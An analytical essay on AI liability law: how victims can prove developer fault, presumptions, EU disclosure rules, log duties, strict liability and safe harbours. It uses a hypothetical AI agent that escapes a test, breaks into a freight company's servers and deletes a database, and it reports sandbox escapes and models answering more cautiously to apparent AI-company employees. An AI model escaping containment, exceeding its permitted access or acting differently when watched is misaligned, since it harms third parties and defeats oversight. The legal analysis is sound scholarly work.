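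An expert witness who tests the model also has to keep her identity from affecting its answers. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and give somewhat more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but an expert who logs in through a staff account could see the model behave more safely than it did when it caused the harm. She would do better to replay the original instructions from the log, without adding anything that reveals the court case.

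## Presumptions and disclosure duties that ease proof of fault

Expert testimony is expensive, and some victims may not find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers of frontier models used to work for the companies that make them, may still hold shares in those companies, and need their cooperation to see new models. A claimant with every relevant document could therefore still lack someone willing to explain them to a jury.

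A court or legislature can keep the fault element but ease this problem by letting the claimant prove a simpler fact, such as that the agent broke into a stranger's servers, as a basis for finding fault. Under a permissive inference, jurors may find the developer careless based on that fact, but they don't have to. Under a presumption, they must find the developer careless unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

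### Inferring fault from the accident

The oldest rule of this kind is res ipsa loquitur. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what the workers had done wrong, but an English court ruled for him because barrels rarely fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

American courts use two main versions of the rule. Under the older one, the claimant must show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan doubts that control helps a court tell careful AI developers from careless ones. A developer can give up control deliberately by publishing its model's weights, or lose it accidentally when its agent escapes. Under the newer version, the accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence by people in the defendant's position.

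The newer version suits AI better, but a court needs to know roughly how often careful developers have such accidents. Suppose the industry carries out 10,000 test runs, 8,000 of them carefully and 2,000 carelessly. If 1 in 1,000 careful runs and 20 in 1,000 careless runs end in an escape, there will be 8 escapes from careful runs and 40 from careless ones. A jury that blames carelessness for an escape will be right 83 percent of the time. But if 10 in 1,000 careful runs end in an escape and the careless rate stays the same, only 40 of the 120 escapes come from careless runs, and the jury will be wrong two-thirds of the time.

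Nobody has these figures for real developers. The inference is safest for behaviour that ordinary precautions reliably prevent, such as an agent reaching the internet from a network that should be offline, and riskiest for behaviour that nobody knows how to eliminate, such as a chatbot's occasional dangerous answer. The developer doesn't have to prove anything in reply, but it would be wise to show how it ran the test, because jurors are prone to hindsight bias.

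The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act contains a similar inference for claims that a developer designed its product without reasonable care. The inference is available if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not "solely" the result of other causes. The word "solely" helps claimants because a user's careless instruction would not defeat the inference if a defect also contributed.

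But the clause lets a court infer a defect, whereas the claim requires a lack of reasonable care. A developer could accept that its product was defective and argue that the claimant still has to prove carelessness. The sponsors could prevent this by extending the inference to lack of reasonable care. The clause, like the bill's strict liability route, would not help the freight company, because it applies only to products that were already defective when sold or distributed.

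### A malfunction doctrine for AI

Many states have a rule in product liability under which a clear malfunction is enough evidence of a defect to reach a jury. Ramakrishnan proposes a version for negligence, which would also cover models that a developer has never sold. He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

- the model acts much as a human agent would, and its act would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a human did it
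- the model violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or by third parties.

An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers and deletes a database would meet either definition, as would a chatbot that encourages its user to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan argues that behaviour this bad is strong evidence that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the risk or knew about the risk and went ahead.

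He recommends a weaker form of the doctrine and mentions a stronger one as an option. In the weaker form, proof of a malfunction satisfies the claimant's burden of production on breach. The case then reaches the jury, which may find negligence without hearing an expert, but the claimant still has to persuade the jury and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In the stronger form, the judge tells jurors to find negligence unless the developer proves that it probably took reasonable care, so the developer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

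Like strict liability, the doctrine may leave the public knowing less about how the developer tested its model. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback, but thinks it wrong to make a victim with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits other people. He also expects victims to keep investigating, because punitive damages, and in practice awards for pain and suffering, depend on how badly the developer behaved. He cites the detailed allegations that the Raine family and others have already made about OpenAI's testing. But those families could not count on a malfunction doctrine and so had a strong reason to allege specific failures, which weakens this evidence.

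The doctrine could also apply when the developer was not at fault. If a criminal spends weeks tricking an AI agent into robbing a bank, the agent has done something that would be a crime if a human did it, even though the developer may have built good safeguards. Courts should probably apply the ordinary rules when a user deliberately induced the behaviour.

The proposal also leaves a gap because it addresses only breach, not causation. A claimant might win the inference that the developer was careless somewhere and still have to show how an unidentified lapse caused the harm. In res ipsa cases, the jury infers that negligence caused the accident, which covers both elements. A court that adopts the malfunction doctrine should say that its inference also covers both.

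### The freight company's case under the doctrine

Without the doctrine, the freight company would not sue, because it would have to spend $400,000 for an even chance of winning $600,000. Suppose it costs $120,000 to prove only the malfunction, using the company's own server records and the developer's log. The company would probably win a little less often under the weaker form than after a full investigation, because jurors would hear less about the developer's conduct. The winning chances in the table are assumptions.

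| Rule | Company's cost | Chance of winning | Company's expected gain from suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $400,000 | 50% | −$100,000 |
| Malfunction doctrine, weaker form | $120,000 | 45% | $150,000 |
| Malfunction doctrine, stronger form | $120,000 | 60% | $240,000 |

The company now sues under either form. Nobody would have sued before, so the developer's expected damages rise from zero to $270,000 under the weaker form and $360,000 under the stronger one.

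A careful developer can reduce that bill by using its records. For about $40,000, it could show the jury the network's configuration, the security check on the connecting software and the results of earlier practice runs. A developer that never checked the software has no comparable evidence. Either developer would have to explain why nobody opened the monitoring alert for more than 17 hours. The doctrine therefore gives developers a reason to test their agents and keep the results, as long as jurors take good evidence of care seriously. If jurors would hold a developer liable whatever it showed them, the doctrine would work like strict liability.

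That matters most for catastrophes a developer could not pay for. Ramakrishnan argues that the developer keeps some incentive to be careful even under the stronger form, because it still has a small chance of persuading a jury. A small chance is not enough for the developer in the earlier example, which has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. Even if careless developers always lost in court, that developer would pay for the advanced safety regime only if careful developers won more than 60 percent of the time.

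### Disclosure orders in the European Union

In much of Europe, claimants have no equivalent of American discovery. The EU addresses this by letting courts order disclosure and apply a presumption against a defendant that does not comply.

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, according to a Council of the EU document. A victim could have asked a court, even before suing, to order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The company could have rebutted this presumption by showing that it had met the duty. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

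A similar procedure survives in the new Product Liability Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive imposes strict liability, so claimants do not have to prove carelessness. But it can be just as hard to prove that software is defective, and legislators could use the same procedure in a rule based on fault. It has five steps:

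1. The claimant sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At the claimant's request, the court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the material in an understandable way.
3. If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
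4. If the developer complies but the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties", for example because the technology is so complex, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, once the claimant has shown that what it is asked to presume is likely.
5. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose parents sue over a chatbot that they say encouraged their son to kill himself. The conversation on his phone should make the claim plausible, and the court can then order the developer to hand over its tests of how the model responds to suicidal users. If the developer refuses, it has to prove that the chatbot was not defective.

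The parents might not need the tests, because a court also presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use. This presumption resembles the stronger form of the malfunction doctrine. A court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI LEAD Act is harsher on products that break such rules, because it deems them defective and gives the developer no express right to rebut that.

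The fourth step looks circular because the claimant must show that a defect is likely before the court will presume one. The rule would add almost nothing in an American civil court, where a claimant only has to show that a fact is more likely than not. It does more in countries such as Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be close to certain of a fact.

The Commission had some evidence that claimants needed help. Its 2018 evaluation of the 1985 directive found that failure to prove the defect or its link with the damage accounted for just over half of rejected claims. In the public consultation before the new directive, many respondents called the burden of proof an obstacle, according to the law firm CMS. But few of the rejected claims in the evaluation can have involved AI, and the figure does not show how many good claims courts rejected, because a claim over a safe product also fails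 for lack of proof.

### National laws and the gap for businesses

The new directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A model version released in November 2026 stays under the old directive, and lawyers long disputed whether the old directive covered software.

Member states have until 9 December to write the new rules into national law, and many will be late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, published in the official gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. A directive binds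 states and not companies, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline cannot simply rely on the new presumptions against a developer.

The national laws also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Sweden and Finland have dropped the word "excessive" from the fourth step in their drafts. Claimants there might therefore need to show only ordinary difficulties. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, and courts may have to decide. CMS's *Transposition Time* reports that a Swedish inquiry also recommended keeping the country's existing disclosure rules while adding the new presumptions. That could weaken the presumption in the third step, because its usefulness depends on the disclosure order.

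Denmark plans to keep an older rule that requires a distributor to prove it was not negligent, but only after the victim has proved a defect, damage and a causal link. This is a reversed burden of persuasion of the sort Ramakrishnan describes.

A European freight company would get nothing under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. The developer also has a defence if it proves that it neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. A developer that ran its test in California should be able to prove that. For a test in Paris, this is less clear, because the directive defines putting into service as a product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that builds a product for its own use.

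The escapes of 2026 have led some politicians to call for a new AI liability law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, have pointed to gaps in the law that leave people and businesses exposed when AI companies' experiments go wrong. Henna Virkkunen, who heads EU technology policy, says the AI Act is enough. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the dispute also divides the centrist parties allied with Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

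The critics are right that there is a gap. Since 2 August the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, but a fine does not compensate a company for a lost database. Reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would not help the freight company much either, because the proposal's disclosure rules covered only high-risk AI systems, and an agent in an internal hacking test probably would not count as one. A new proposal would have to cover general-purpose models, including those a developer uses only internally.

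### When the records are missing

A developer cannot disclose a log it never kept, even under a court order. American courts have dealt with a similar problem in wage cases since *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946). Workers at a Michigan pottery wanted pay for the time they spent walking to their benches and preparing to work. Federal law required their employer to record working hours, but the employer's records did not show how long these tasks took.

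The Supreme Court held that a worker who proves he did unpaid work needs only enough evidence to support a "just and reasonable inference" about how much he did. The employer must then prove the exact amount or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court can award approximate damages. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at an Iowa pork plant used this rule to rely on an expert's estimate of how long they took to put on protective gear, because Tyson had not recorded the time. The Court upheld a verdict of about $2.9 million.

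The federal rule on lost electronic data, Rule 37(e), is much narrower.

| | *Mt. Clemens* | Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty to keep records begins | As soon as the employee starts work | When a party should expect a lawsuit |
| What makes the strongest remedy available | The employer's records are inadequate | The party failed to take reasonable steps, nothing can replace the data, and the party meant to deprive its opponent of it |
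| Effect | The worker's reasonable estimate stands unless the employer disproves it | The jury may assume that the data was unfavourable, or the judge may end the case |

An AI statute could follow the wage cases. It could require frontier developers to keep logs of every agent's tool calls, including those made during internal tests, for three years. If a log were missing, the court would presume that it would have shown what the claimant reasonably alleges. Suppose the freight company traces the intruder to a cloud machine that the developer rented, but the developer has deleted its log. The court would presume that the agent deleted the database and that the monitoring software raised an alert. The developer could rebut these presumptions with other records, such as the cloud provider's.

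The presumption would help less with reasonable care, because even a complete log is weak evidence of whether the developer took it. A statute could also require developers to keep test reports and approvals. But if a developer never ran a test, there would be no report to keep, and the court would need to presume carelessness from the failure to run it.

The claimant should still have to connect the attack to the developer, just as the pottery workers had to prove they had done unpaid work. Otherwise any company with a crashed database could blame an AI developer whose logs were incomplete. Keeping everything also has drawbacks. The officials who narrowed Rule 37(e) in 2015 worried that companies were storing huge amounts of data for fear of sanctions. AI developers' data would include private conversations, so a legislature would do better to limit the duty to keep records to agents' actions.

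A developer might also prefer the presumption to producing its evidence. Suppose its log would prove recklessness and add $3 million in punitive damages to the freight company's $600,000. If a missing log leads only to a presumption of negligence, the developer saves $3 million by deleting it. To deter this, the statute would have to presume recklessness when a log is missing or impose a fine larger than the saving. The EU's presumption for failing to disclose has the same weakness because it establishes only a defect. A developer with damning test results may be willing to lose one case to keep them from hundreds of other victims.

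A recital to the Product Liability Directive applies the presumption of defect to products that cannot log their own operation as the law requires. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them, and the AI Act's logging duties do not begin until December 2027.

### Linking a missing test to the harm

A claimant who proves that the developer skipped a test still has to prove that running it would have prevented the harm. Weil argues for strict liability because of this difficulty.

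Ramakrishnan's reply relies partly on the heeding presumption, which courts developed for missing warnings. If a court applied this presumption to a missing test, it would assume that the developer would have acted on the result.

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the test would have revealed the danger, an 80 percent chance that the developer would then have tried to fix it, and an 80 percent chance that the fix would have worked. Together, these give a 45 percent chance that the test would have prevented the injury, so the claimant loses. If the court presumes that the developer would have tried to fix the danger, the chance rises to 56 percent and the claimant wins. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it usually ignores bad test results, but any sensible lawyer would advise against doing so.

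The heeding presumption does not help to prove that the test would have found anything, but *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is more useful on that point. Doctors at a naval hospital gave Patricia Zuchowicz twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to show that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had made her ill. Judge Calabresi allowed the inference that it had, reasoning that an overdose is wrongful precisely because it makes such side effects more likely.

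By the same reasoning, if an agent escapes after its developer skipped the containment tests, a jury could infer that skipping them contributed to the escape. The jury could not infer this if the developer had skipped only the tests for biological weapons skills. The comparison with a drug is imperfect, because an overdose harms the patient directly, while a test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. A claimant may therefore also need the heeding presumption.

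Two other cases that Ramakrishnan cites are closer analogies to a missing containment test. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved the man, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a California motel pool that had no lifeguard and lacked the required sign saying that none was on duty. The court made the motel prove that its lapse had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A containment test would likewise have produced evidence of what the agent could do.

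These cases counter Weil's claim that negligence law does not work when a test is missing, but a judge might not apply the same reasoning to AI. A legislature could write that reasoning into a statute. Under such a statute, if a developer failed to run a test it had promised in its safety framework, and the harm was of a kind the test was meant to detect, the court would presume that the failure caused the harm. A developer that still had the same model version could rebut the presumption by running the test late and showing that it would not have revealed the danger.

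## Rules that replace fault with an easier question

Presumptions make carelessness easier to prove, but the parties can still end up arguing about it at trial. A legislature can instead make liability depend on a question that courts can usually answer more easily, such as whether the model caused the harm, whether the company broke a specific rule or whether an executive signed a false certificate. But the answers may be weaker evidence of how dangerously the developer behaved.

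### The case for strict liability

In the 1860s, water from a new reservoir in England flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The judges in *Rylands v Fletcher* held that people who bring something dangerous onto their land must pay for the damage that naturally follows if it escapes. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the reservoir to the sandbox that OpenAI's models escaped from in July. But it adds that courts have since reduced the rule to a branch of private nuisance that covers isolated escapes from land. The rule would be hard to apply to an agent that left through a network connection.

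The American category of abnormally dangerous activities is a better fit, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI belongs in it. Courts are slow to add activities to the category, so supporters want legislatures to add advanced AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states published in July 2026, would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous. The developer would be liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. The bill defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Illinois's SB 3444 would start to protect developers at almost the same level of harm.

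The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, justifies it partly on the grounds that fault is hard to prove from outside the company. This argument is strongest for small claims such as the freight company's, where proving fault costs more than the case is worth. After a catastrophe, thousands of victims can share that cost. Because the bill covers only catastrophic harm, it doesn't help the claimants who have the most trouble proving fault.

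Under strict liability, the court also does not have to decide what careful developers do. Weil (2025) reports in *The case for AI liability* that Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, has argued that it is too early to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. A court would not need those norms to apply strict liability.

Weil makes a different argument in the manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026). Weil says that courts judging negligence look for a precaution that the defendant should have taken. If a model does harm through behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", there was no such precaution, so the victim loses. Ramakrishnan quotes this argument and disputes it.

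Ramakrishnan again answers that going ahead can itself be careless. This time he cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, in which Lord Reid said that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, "it should not be played there at all". Judges excuse some risky choices, such as a driver's decision to take a longer route for the view, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of releasing a model that might behave dangerously. He thinks a developer that told a jury it had no way of reducing the danger would risk punitive damages.

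He has the stronger argument about what courts can do, but his answer does not cover a justified release. If a model's benefits outweighed a risk that nobody could remove, the developer was not negligent, and the people the model injured get nothing under his rule. Weil would compensate them. Better evidence would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who should bear the losses from a reasonable risk.

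### What strict liability could discourage

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does while collecting only part of the benefit. In one of his examples, a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose each answer is worth $3 to society, of which the developer earns 10 cents. If one answer in a million contributes to $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $1 per answer. Answering is worthwhile, and a court would probably find it reasonable. Under strict liability, though, the developer would lose 90 cents on each answer, so it would train the model to refuse.

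Weil and Shavell have both suggested subsidies as a remedy. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how the model responds to any particular question. In the example, the developer would still lose 90 cents per answer, however large its research grant. Only a payment of at least 90 cents for each answer would help, and no government could set such payments for everything a general-purpose model does.

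Hacking tools raise a similar problem because attackers and defenders use the same ones. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled an AI service that both sides buy. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), compensating victims weakens their defences and raises attackers' profits. With a single provider and fixed access to cybersecurity, partial liability can be justified in his model, but full liability cannot if the service is worth having.

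A legislature could limit strict liability to dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that it could say which capabilities are dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid unaided presumably qualifies. He asks whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code would too, or one that finds them only in simple code. The three models differ in how much risk they create and what would justify that risk, which a court would consider in a negligence case anyway.

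The Future of Life Institute's bill partly avoids this problem by basing liability mainly on how much harm occurred. However, it counts all deaths from a developer's models over any 12 months, even if they happened in separate events. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 separate deaths in a year through bad medical answers or conversations about suicide. The developer would then be strictly liable for the kind of everyday conversation that Ramakrishnan worries about. Limiting the bill to single events would mostly solve this, but it would also exclude a chatbot that causes many separate deaths.

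Strict liability for malfunctions may also impose what Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He points out that developers usually state a safety measure as an outcome, such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction, however good the design. Geistfeld would ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning. That test could work for a chatbot's users, but the freight company was never a consumer and received no warning. The institute's bill does not create this tax, because liability under the bill does not depend on whether the developer had a safety measure.

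### What strict liability leaves to prove

A claimant under the model bill still has to prove that a particular developer's model caused the harm. The bill helps a little by ruling out the defence that the model acted by itself or unexpectedly. It also makes every developer that contributed to the model liable for the whole loss, leaving them to divide it among themselves. But it does not require anyone to keep logs.

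Causation is hardest to prove when a criminal used the model. If someone releases a pathogen after asking an AI system for advice, the developer will say that the person could have done it without the system. Evidence of carelessness can make a judge more lenient on causation, but under strict liability the claimant might not have any. Ramakrishnan expects judges' views about fault to influence such cases anyway, without anyone saying so. He also suggests, more speculatively, that judges might dismiss more cases for lack of causation. Claimants who wanted punitive damages would still have to prove recklessness or something like it.

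Plaintiffs must also prove that the total harm passed $1 billion, which would take 1,667 victims losing $600,000 each. The bill lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, which could exclude a company that lost only $600,000 of that total. The drafters presumably meant to include anyone who suffered part of the total, and should make that explicit in the bill.

If a developer has published a model's weights, the bill covers only "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. A claimant might therefore have to show what the developer should have expected, which is close to the constructive knowledge the bill was meant to make irrelevant.

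Other scholars would use no-fault rules more selectively. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different approaches for different AI harms. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* suggests a federal scheme for some systems, modelled on workers' compensation. Victims would receive fixed benefits from an agency without anyone asking who was careless, and would lose the right to sue under state law. This would suit someone with a modest injury and no money for experts, but it would end the lawsuits that expose a developer's records.

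### Failure to prevent

Under section 7 of the UK Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business. Prosecutors have to prove the bribe, but not that any director knew of it. The company's only defence is to prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

Unlike the law on corporate manslaughter, section 7 has been used successfully against large companies. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay €991 million in Britain and make reforms to settle five counts. In return, prosecutors suspended the charges, so Airbus was not convicted. Petrofac, an oil services company, pleaded guilty to seven counts in 2021 and had to pay £77 million. Neither case tested what "adequate" means, because neither company tried to prove that its procedures were adequate.

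The first jury to consider the defence convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, in 2018. The firm had reported the bribes itself, and it argued that a business of its size didn't need elaborate rules. The judge imposed no penalty because the firm was by then dormant and had no assets.

A similar offence for fraud came into force on 1 September 2025. It applies only to large organisations, which can defend themselves by proving that they had reasonable prevention procedures or that it was reasonable to have none. It covers only fraud committed since then, so it is too new to judge. An equivalent offence for helping others to evade tax took effect in 2017, but prosecutors did not bring the first charge until 2025, which shows that shifting the burden of proof doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the law.

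The bribery record is still encouraging, though some of the success came because bribes leave payment records and because French and American authorities were also investigating Airbus. A similar rule for AI could make a developer liable when its agent breaks into someone else's computers, unless the developer proves that it had reasonable containment procedures. The statute should describe the act and leave out the crime's mental element. SB 3444 refers to conduct that would be a crime "if committed by a human", so the parties could argue about what the imaginary human was thinking.

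### Breaking a specific rule

A court can also treat the breach of a safety law as negligence in itself, under the doctrine of negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied this rule to someone who drove a buggy at night without the lights required by statute. According to the legal site Lawfare, courts often treat such a breach as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred.

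The proviso can defeat a claim. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the order was meant to stop disease from spreading, so the claimant lost.

The freight company could meet the same objection under California's SB 53. Suppose the developer's framework promised that an engineer would watch every agent test, and nobody watched this one. The developer violated the statute by breaking that promise. But SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. The developer would argue that the legislature was not thinking of a $600,000 loss. The company could answer that the act expressly covers cyberattacks by models without meaningful human oversight, and that precautions against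 large attacks also stop small ones. Either argument could win, but a legislature could settle the matter by stating that a breach of the framework is evidence of negligence in any suit over harm that keeping the promise would have helped to prevent.

If no statute makes the framework binding, its breach carries less weight. Many courts let jurors see a company's internal rules but refuse to treat them as the legal standard of care, because doing so would punish companies for setting stricter rules than the law requires.

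A binding framework also rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that an engineer will watch every agent test, then leaves ten of its 500 tests that year unwatched. At up to $1 million per violation, it could owe California $10 million. A rival that promises only "appropriate oversight" might owe nothing, even if it leaves 200 tests unwatched.

Securities law already works this way. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders claimed that a health insurer had misled them with statements about its commitment to obeying the law. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the statements were too generic for investors to rely on. A lawyer who has read that decision will suggest writing "we are committed to rigorous testing" and deleting any statement that contains a number.

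A statute could reduce this incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to state which tests the developer will run, when it will run them and who can stop a release. It could also set a default rule, such as a requirement to keep an engineer on duty at all times, that applies whenever a framework is silent or unclear.

### Executives who sign

A law can make particular people in a company personally responsible for what it does. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every US public company to certify its financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the act was wilful.

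The threat has seldom led to a conviction at trial. The first chief executive to face the charge was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. His signature proved that he had certified the accounts, but prosecutors also had to prove that he knew they were false. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, yet a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005.

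That question does not arise under a less famous part of the act. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and finance chief must return bonuses and profits from selling its shares over the following year. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million although regulators had not accused him of wrongdoing. An AI law could similarly require executives to return their bonuses after a developer breaks its framework.

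Certificates can also produce evidence. Executives who must sign one tend to ask their subordinates for signed statements first. SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. If the head of containment testing had to tell that officer in writing that every test had run, any skipped test would lead to either a false written statement or a warning to the officer. This helps when knowledge is scattered among employees. A statute could also treat the certifying officer as a managing agent, which would make punitive damages easier to obtain in California. By contrast, SB 3444 requires a developer to certify to the attorney general only that it has signed a qualifying federal agreement, and the bill sets no penalty for a false certificate.

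Food and drug law goes furthest in removing the need to prove fault. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, told him, and found more when they returned. Park was fined $250, and in *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction without requiring proof that he took part in the violation or intended it. It was enough that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it.

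Prosecutors use the Park doctrine sparingly, mostly after serious harm. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, part of the group that sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them. Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose egg company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, were sentenced to three months in jail. These cases show that the charge can succeed, but there are too few of them to tell whether it makes other executives more careful.

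For AI, the doctrine would work best alongside a specific rule, such as a requirement that someone be on duty during tests. Prosecutors could easily prove that nobody was on duty during the agent's test and that a named officer had the power to assign someone. If the offence were instead a failure to take reasonable care, they would have to prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt. Prison is hard to justify for an officer who did not know of the violation, so fines and a ban on running such tests seem more suitable for a first offence.

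### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a developer from some or all liability if it meets a set condition. California's SB 813, proposed by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. An early version gave developers of certified models a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage.

A court can easily check whether a certificate existed on the day of the accident. Developers would also have a reason to let outsiders examine their systems, and the certifier's file would already exist before any lawsuit. But developers might pursue the certificate instead of taking care. In its commentary on an earlier California bill, LawAI objected that developers should ask how to make their systems safe, "not just what boxes they have to check".

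In the earlier example of containment tests, two rounds were best for society, at a total cost of $120,000 including the expected harm. If the certifier requires only one round and the certificate gives full protection, the developer will stop after one. It spends $30,000 and pays nothing if the agent escapes, while the total cost to society rises to $150,000. Certifiers that compete for customers also have a reason to require less testing.

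A certificate deserves more protection when the check behind it was more thorough. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked most state-law claims over its design. Regulators spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each such device, and the maker could not change the design without their permission. AI developers often update their models, and auditors have no agreed standard for testing them.

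A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would be safer than immunity. It should cover only the version the certifier examined and end as soon as the developer learns of a danger it has not reported. Claimants should also get the certifier's file.

Loose wording in SB 3444 could widen its safe harbour. A developer that has produced a similar protocol and signed up to certain EU requirements is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which also requires that the developer did not cause the harm recklessly. A developer could therefore argue that signing up to the EU requirements protects it in Illinois even if it was reckless. A judge would probably reject this argument, since a state of mind is not something a developer complies with, but the sponsors could rule it out by adding a sentence. Another clause treats a developer as complying with the whole act if it complies with another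 state's "substantially similar" framework, but does not say who decides what is similar.

### Two redrafts of SB 3444

One redraft would replace SB 3444's recklessness test with a defined duty:

> A developer is liable for critical harm that its frontier model causes or materially enables, unless the developer proves that it
>
> 1. tested that version of the model for the kind of conduct that led to the harm, or could not reasonably have foreseen such conduct;
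> 2. took reasonable steps to remove or contain each danger its tests revealed, and tested whether those steps worked; and
> 3. had a person on duty who received the model's safety alerts and could stop the model.

The rule keeps the word "reasonable" because nobody can specify in advance the right response to every test result. But the developer now has to prove that its response was reasonable, and most of the other requirements can be checked against records. A developer that publishes its model's weights could never satisfy the third condition, so a legislature that wants to encourage open release would need a different condition for those developers, such as longer testing by outsiders.

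A strict version could read:

> A developer is liable for critical harm that its frontier model causes while acting without meaningful human intervention, no matter how careful the developer was or how unexpected the model's conduct was.

This version excludes harm by people who misuse a model, which is where Ramakrishnan's objection about lost benefits is strongest. An agent's escape from a test benefits nobody, although strict liability would still make the research more expensive.

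Both versions need these supporting clauses:

> This section applies to internal testing and use. Damage to property includes loss of data. A developer must keep a log of its agents' actions for three years. If the log is missing and the claimant connects the harm to the developer, the court shall presume that the model acted as the claimant reasonably alleges. Agreements with other governments and compliance with other states' laws are evidence of care but do not prevent liability.

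Suppose the agent wipes the records of the whole freight industry and causes $2 billion in damage. The table shows what each side would bring to court.

| Issue | Defined duty | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent did it | Victims: server records and the developer's log | The same |
| Whether losses reached $1 billion | Victims: accounts and repair bills from enough companies | The same |
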